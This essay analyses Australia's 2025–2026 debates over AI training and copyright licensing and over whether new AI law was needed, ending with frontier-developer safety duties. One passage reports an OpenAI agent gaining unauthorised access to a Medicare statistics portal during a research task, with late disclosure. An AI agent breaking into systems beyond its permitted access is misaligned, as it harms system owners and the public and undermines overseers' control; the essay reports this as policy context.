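Annabelle Herd of ARIA called this nonsense. Jenke (2026), in *ARIA, APRA AMCOS Heads Respond To Calls For Pro-AI Copyright Overhaul*, quotes her as saying that four deals, one with each of the three major labels and one with Merlin, which represents independents, would license around 80 per cent of the world's sound recordings. Her example answers Farquhar well on recorded music, where a few companies control most of the rights. But a licence for a recording does not cover the copyright in the song itself, and no comparable body licenses everything people have written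 on the web. Dean Ormston, who runs APRA AMCOS, said AI companies did not want to pay. APRA AMCOS later told a parliamentary committee that no major AI company had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years.

Farquhar's argument had shifted since 2025, when he defended training without payment. In the remarks Jenke quotes, he criticises the need to make individual deals, but it is unclear from them whether he would now accept a compulsory fee. Herd thought he still wanted free access, and he may, but a statutory licence would address his June objection as well as a free exception would.

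By July the AI companies had moved further, offering not only data centres but a kind of annual subscription, paid into a fund for creators, if Australia gave them the exception. Josephine Johnston, chief executive of the Copyright Agency, objected that a fund would leave creators dependent on future governments and on the "largesse" of technology companies. She has a point, because a company that needs a licence can be sued if it uses work without paying, while a company that pays into a fund can ask to pay less once its data centre is running. But the offer also shows how little support remained for free use, since even the companies that stood to gain most from it were by now bargaining over the price.

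Stanciuc reported that Labor was split. Rowland refused to change her position on copyright, while Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, was responsible for attracting AI investment. On 1 July, musicians and writers, including the novelist Anna Funder and the children's author Andy Griffiths, went to Parliament House to ask the government to "hold the line it drew in October", as Herd put it in ArtistDirect's *Australian Creatives Rally at Parliament House to Push AI Licensing Reforms* (2026).

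### What the prime minister promised

Two weeks later Albanese appeared to give them everything they wanted. In his University of Sydney speech on 15 July he said that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, including control of "the price and value of their work". He said anything less was theft. In a radio interview he said the law he had in mind would require control and payment. Jenke (2026) reports in *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'* that Herd took the speech as a message to AI companies to "get on with licensing".

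Taken literally, the promise rules out a statutory licence, since the novelist could neither refuse nor set her price. Extended collective licensing also fits it poorly, because she could leave the scheme but not set the fee while she stayed in. Only the voluntary licence gives her what Albanese described. Yet Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* lists statutory and collective licensing among the models Rowland was still consulting on after the speech. Asked in a radio interview the next day whether she would consider a flat fee, Rowland did not rule it out, but said the government would not trade away creators' "control and payment".

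### The leaked options

The contradiction became public on 15 September, when David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled confidential consultation documents titled *AI on Australian Terms*. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. The first was a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from legal claims if it meets set conditions. A developer that had signed deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material whose owner had not protected it. The second was a form of extended collective licensing. Under both, creators who wanted to keep their work out would have to "digitally protect" it.

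The first option could be worse for the novelist than a statutory licence. Suppose the law required ten deals, and the developer signed them with ten large publishers and record companies, but not with the small Tasmanian press that published her book. The developer could then use the book unless she had protected it, and would owe her nothing under the deals. Her position would be the same as under Farquhar's exception, except that she could opt out, with the same practical limits as in Europe. The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called the plan a text-and-data-mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on", which was accurate for owners outside the deals.

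Labor said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation. By November the options had changed somewhat. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) describes the two options as a central fund for creators, paid for by AI companies, and a minimum number of deals.

### An exception "in all but name"

More than 60 signatories, only a handful of them Australian, wrote to Albanese on 19 October. In the letter, published by the News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, they said the proposals would amount to a broad exception "in all but name". They objected to safe harbours, a fund and extended collective licensing because each would let a developer take work first and leave the owner to object.

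The charge is right about consent, but it overstates the problem with money, because a fund or a collective scheme would pay creators something, while the exception that Rowland rejected would have paid them nothing. Most writers care about that difference, though not those who would refuse at any price.

Many foreign organisations signed because a developer training a model in Queensland would copy books from around the world. The Authors Guild warned its American members in *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026) that the change would apply to authors from any country. The Digital Creators Coalition added that a fund only for Australians would break the free trade agreement with the United States, which requires Australia to treat American copyright owners no less favourably than its own. Such a fund would also leave foreign owners unpaid for their work, but paying everyone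 may leave Australians with a tiny share.

The letter also cited the three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The test allows countries to make exceptions only in certain special cases, and only if the exceptions do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Commercial training on nearly everything published is hard to describe as a special case. Payment would reduce the harm to owners, but it would not by itself satisfy the other two steps.

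Rod Sims, who as head of the competition regulator designed the code that made Google and Meta pay Australian news publishers, said the changes could make Australia a "tax haven" for AI companies. He wanted the companies to negotiate or let courts settle the dispute, and he warned that foreign copyright owners might bring a constitutional challenge, since the federal parliament may acquire property only "on just terms". As with a tax haven, looser copyright would draw training centres to Australia only if Australia offered terms that owners cannot be made to accept elsewhere, which is a weakness in the investment case.

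### The committee's recommendation

Parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). The committee reported on 24 November. In Recommendation 31, it asked the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to be paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. Bansal (2026, *AI is learning from creators' work*) points out that the committee did not say how the payment would work. The committee also recommended that developers disclose what they train on, which would at least let a novelist find out whether anyone had used her book.

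Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported that the opposition backed finding a new way to compensate artists. That position is compatible with Cash's attack on the leaked options two months earlier, because the recommendation leaves open the choice between a fund, a collective scheme and easier voluntary deals. The Coalition could support paying artists in November and still vote against a safe harbour in 2027.

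The music industry still opposed any change in the law. APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control, and titled its statement *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026).

Four days before the committee reported, the law firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal sees a conflict between a payment scheme and the class action, because the scheme would let developers train once they pay, while the class action would rest on the claim that they needed permission first. Shine would have to show that some of the copying took place in Australia. If it could, a new licence would not excuse past copying unless parliament made the law retrospective.

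## Was he right that Australia needed no new AI law?

Farquhar spent one sentence of his Press Club address on whether Australia needed new AI law. He believed that "our current regulations are broadly fit for the AI age", and said that uncertainty about future legislation was already deterring international investment, but did not name an investor who had stayed away.

Farquhar's case was reasonable for ordinary uses of AI, which existing law mostly covers, but weak for the companies that build frontier models. By November 2026 the government was planning a regulator for those companies. A clear law can remove the uncertainty that puts investors off just as well as a promise not to legislate can.

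Farquhar allowed for some new AI laws by qualifying his claim with "broadly", and he wanted parliament to change copyright law at once. But the legal changes he asked for would have made AI easier to build or use, and he proposed no new duties for the companies that build it.

### The Tech Council's longer case

The Tech Council of Australia made a fuller argument before Farquhar became its chair. In 2023 it welcomed a discussion paper on the risks of AI released by Ed Husic, then the industry minister. Kate Pounder, then the council's chief executive, said Australia should start discussing whether it needed stronger governance, which she thought mattered as much for "investment certainty" as for protecting consumers. Two years later, Farquhar mentioned future law only as a source of uncertainty.

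The Tech Council of Australia explained its position in *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, its October 2023 submission to a state parliamentary inquiry. It pointed out that privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination and workplace safety laws are technology-neutral, so they apply whatever tool a company uses. Specialist regulators add rules for riskier products. For example, the medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, had already issued guidance on medical software. The risk of an AI system also depends on its use, since a mistake in surgery matters more than one in a company's internal paperwork. The Council therefore wanted governments to build on existing laws and fill any gaps, without "a new overarching AI Act or regulator".

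The Council compared AI with manufacturing, which covers so many products that no government tried to regulate it with a single law. The comparison helps the Council less than it seems to, because Australian consumer law makes the manufacturers of almost all consumer goods liable for safety defects, whatever their industry. A general law can set a minimum duty and leave the details to specialists.

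The Council also admitted that existing law had problems. Regulators had not explained how their laws applied to AI, nobody coordinated the regulators, and privacy and copyright law were out of date. It was also unclear who was responsible when several companies were involved in one system. For example, an employer might buy a recruitment tool that ranks older applicants lower, and the toolmaker might have built it on another company's model. Discrimination law applies to the employer, but it is harder to say what legal duties the other two companies have to the applicant.

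The Council and Farquhar both worried about uncertainty, but in 2023 the Council blamed unclear existing law, which governments can fix only by acting, while in 2025 Farquhar blamed the prospect of new law.

### The mandatory guardrails

Husic proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI on 5 September 2024. They would have bound both the companies that develop AI and those that use it. A bank that let AI decide on loans, for example, would probably have had to:

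- test the system before using it and monitor it afterwards;
- let a person step in;
- tell applicants that AI was involved, and give them a way to challenge a refusal;
- keep records and certify that it had complied.

The remaining guardrails dealt with accountability, risk management, data quality and sharing information with other companies in the supply chain. Whether a use was high-risk would have depended on how severely and widely it could harm society or people's rights, health, safety or legal position. The proposal also covered general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance.

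Husic offered three ways to put the guardrails into law. Parliament could amend existing laws where needed, pass a framework law that adapted them together, or pass a standalone AI Act. In its *TCA Summary*, a briefing for members, the Tech Council of Australia welcomed the proposals as "crucial steps" and favoured options that used established regulators. It wanted to know where the threshold for high risk would lie, whether companies would assess themselves, and how enforcement would work. These questions suggest that the Council expected some binding rules and could accept them.

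In its interim report of August 2025, the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause the guardrails until it had finished looking for gaps in existing law. The Commission considered AI-specific rules a last resort, for harms that neither existing law nor a new technology-neutral rule could deal with.

In November 2025 the Tech Council objected to a New South Wales bill on AI and other digital systems at work. The bill added duties to the state's existing work safety law, which looks like the targeted reform the Council had recommended two years earlier. But the Council had also asked for national coordination, and a rule for one state works against that. A company that prefers existing law to an AI Act may still dislike the changes a government makes to it.

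### The case for a single Act

Husic lost his ministry in May 2025 but kept arguing for an AI Act. He said one law for the whole economy would give companies consistent duties, while amending one statute after another would leave government reacting to each new problem.

Some risks also fall under several laws. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, called reliance on older laws "a structural gamble" because AI could affect privacy, competition, employment, national security and democratic integrity all at once. Each regulator might handle its own part properly while nobody was responsible for the whole. This is a good argument for coordination, but an office could do much of the coordinating without a new Act.

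The case for a new law is strongest for frontier developers. A hospital answers to health regulators for how it uses a model, but the laws on the Council's list did not clearly require the model's developer to let outsiders test it, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents to the government. The Council's approach works best when a company chooses a particular use for AI and can assess its risk, but a general-purpose agent can cause harm during a task that nobody would have classed as high-risk.

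In the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, 7.30, ABC* (2025), on 6 August, Treasurer Jim Chalmers described a "middle path" between leaving AI unchecked and trying to reverse its spread. He wanted enough regulation to protect people and as little as possible beyond that. Asked whether he had dropped the idea of a separate AI Act, he did not take a side, saying that the content of the rules mattered more than whether they came in one Act or several. He was right about that, since Husic's own guardrails could have become law in any of three ways. But it is hard to disagree with a middle path until someone specifies which duties it would include.

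### Extreme risks

Six days later Ferguson asked Farquhar whether anything about AI scared him. Farquhar said there were "some crazy, out there scenarios", but that he thought "the chances are very low" and focused on the positives. In the exchange Startup Daily reported, he did not say which scenarios he meant or why he thought them unlikely.

Farquhar came close to giving a reason why Australia needed no new AI law in his Press Club address, where he observed that people call AI "mysterious and dangerous", much as they had once feared electric trains. It is unclear whether he has given a fuller one. The comparison shows that people can overestimate the danger of a new technology, but not that they are doing so now. Electricity also became safe partly because governments imposed wiring rules and required electricians to be licensed.

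Even if Farquhar is right about the odds, the law may still need to address these scenarios. If a disaster would cost Australia $1 trillion and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, removing the risk would be worth about $1 billion a year. Governments use this reasoning to regulate dams and aircraft. To show that frontier AI needs no such rules, Farquhar would have to argue that the chance is close to zero, or that the rules would not reduce it.

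### The government changes course

For seven months Australia had roughly the policy the Council wanted. The National AI Plan of December 2025 contained neither an AI Act nor the mandatory guardrails. The government would rely mainly on existing law and voluntary guidance and introduce "targeted laws where needed", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. It also planned an AI Safety Institute, a government body to study and test advanced models.

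On 15 July 2026 Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI, and an Office of AI in his own department to design them. The law firm Baker McKenzie called this a shift from the December plan. The standards at first mostly covered data centres and copyright. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the new office must also "unlock AI training in Australia", so the same officials must attract AI companies and write the rules for them.

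Albanese said on television that Australia could either let AI take its course "without any control or regulation" or shape it (Prime Minister of Australia, *Television interview*). This was unfair to opponents of a new AI law, because existing laws already controlled a good deal. But he shared some of Farquhar's concern. In a speech quoted in Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*, he said that trying to legislate for every risk could lead to Australia "missing out on investment altogether".

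Five days later the government listed its priorities for AI consumer safety. They included a digital duty of care, which the Attorney-General's Department said would require AI companies to build in safety and act to prevent potential harm. The government also planned to modernise privacy law, improve AI safety at work, regulate automated decisions by federal agencies and examine how shops use personal data to set prices. Most of these measures address one subject at a time, as the Council had recommended, but their number casts some doubt on the claim that Australia's regulations were broadly fit.

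Henry Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology's law school, said the priorities were mostly old initiatives that the government had put off for months or even years. Delay is the main weakness of the Council's approach, because filling gaps one law at a time works only if governments actually fill them.

### A regulator for frontier developers

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

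The government answered on 10 November with plans for a safety regulator and new duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists six. Companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls while developing and deploying their models;
2. manage serious risks from those models;
3. allow independent evaluations;
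4. report incidents quickly;
5. publish their safety and security frameworks;
6. comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

The regulator could impose "significant" penalties, but the government has not said how large. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. The duties are part of the AI standards legislation, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. The government said in July that it expected to bring the legislation to parliament in early 2027, but it gave no date in November.

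The incident exposed a gap that Farquhar's description of existing law as "broadly fit" overlooks. Australia's data breach law requires the organisation that holds personal information to report a breach, but doesn't require an AI developer to report that its agent has broken into a system. Albanese said the agent had obtained no personal details, so the harm was small, but the government still needed to know about the break-in.

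The incident does not prove that Husic's 2024 proposal would have worked, because none of its ten guardrails expressly required developers to report incidents to the government. The guardrails were also much broader than the new duties. They would have required the bank in the earlier example to give rejected applicants a way to challenge the decision, whereas the bank would have no duty to them under the November plan unless it also built frontier models.

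The Council's position has largely survived for most companies. In *Australia to legislate safety rules for frontier AI* (Sugue, 2026), Angela Colantuono, who runs the software company SAP in Australia and New Zealand, said frontier models had "consumed most of the oxygen" although most organisations would benefit from AI through business software. She welcomed the announcement but wanted the government to be clear about which AI it was regulating. If the final law covers only the most advanced developers, it will not be the overarching Act or regulator that the Council opposed in 2023.

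### Would new law deter investors?

An investor planning a data centre that will run for 20 years wants to know what the rules will be. A law is harder to reverse than a policy statement, and a company can work out what complying with it will cost. A later government can break a promise not to legislate, and in Australia the same government changed its mind within eight months. When the December plan came out, the Lowy Institute commentary warned that a light touch might lead to "regulatory upheaval later".

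Microsoft made a similar argument on the day of Albanese's July speech. In *Microsoft backs Australian Government AI framework*, Lagonsin (2026) quotes Jane Livesey, the head of Microsoft's Australian business, as saying that central coordination would "give business leaders greater certainty for faster decisions". Her support is useful evidence against Farquhar because Microsoft is the kind of large investor he wanted to attract. But Microsoft had already announced its Australian investment and had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government. It can also afford lawyers that a start-up cannot, and Livesey spoke four months before the government announced the frontier safety duties.

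Other executives agreed with her. In *Australia's tech leaders back Albanese's AI strategy* (Tarre, 2026), several said clearer regulation could remove uncertainty that had slowed boardroom decisions. Companies that buy AI may gain too. Cornelius Mare of the security company Fortinet told Sugue that independent evaluation and rapid reporting would give organisations a clearer basis for trusting the systems they adopt.

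Farquhar's argument is stronger for the period between a law's announcement and its passage. In *From Principles to Power Points* (2026), the lawyers Mansour, Thomas and colleagues warned that the energy and water rules could delay final investment decisions on data centres. They noted that the government had not yet defined a large data centre, explained how it would treat high-risk uses or said who would enforce the standards. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, in *AI opportunity significant, but detail will be critical* (2026), saw a genuine chance to attract investment but also wanted the details. The November plan added penalties of unknown size and did not estimate the cost of compliance.

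Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic signed its conditional Queensland lease two months after Albanese announced mandatory standards and well before anyone could read the bill. The lease shows only that unfinished law doesn't necessarily stop a company from planning.

Farquhar was still calling for less red tape in September 2025, according to Sinha (2025) in *Innovate, don't just import AI, tech industry group chief tells Australia*. By February 2026 the Tech Council was asking for regulatory clarity to encourage investment, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Tech Council of Australia Calls for Greater AI Consultation* (2026). A well-drafted law could provide that clarity. There is no known public response from the Council or Farquhar to the July standards or the November regulator. A firm position would be awkward for the Council because, according to Sinha, it represents both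 Microsoft, which welcomed the national framework, and OpenAI, whose agent prompted the regulator.
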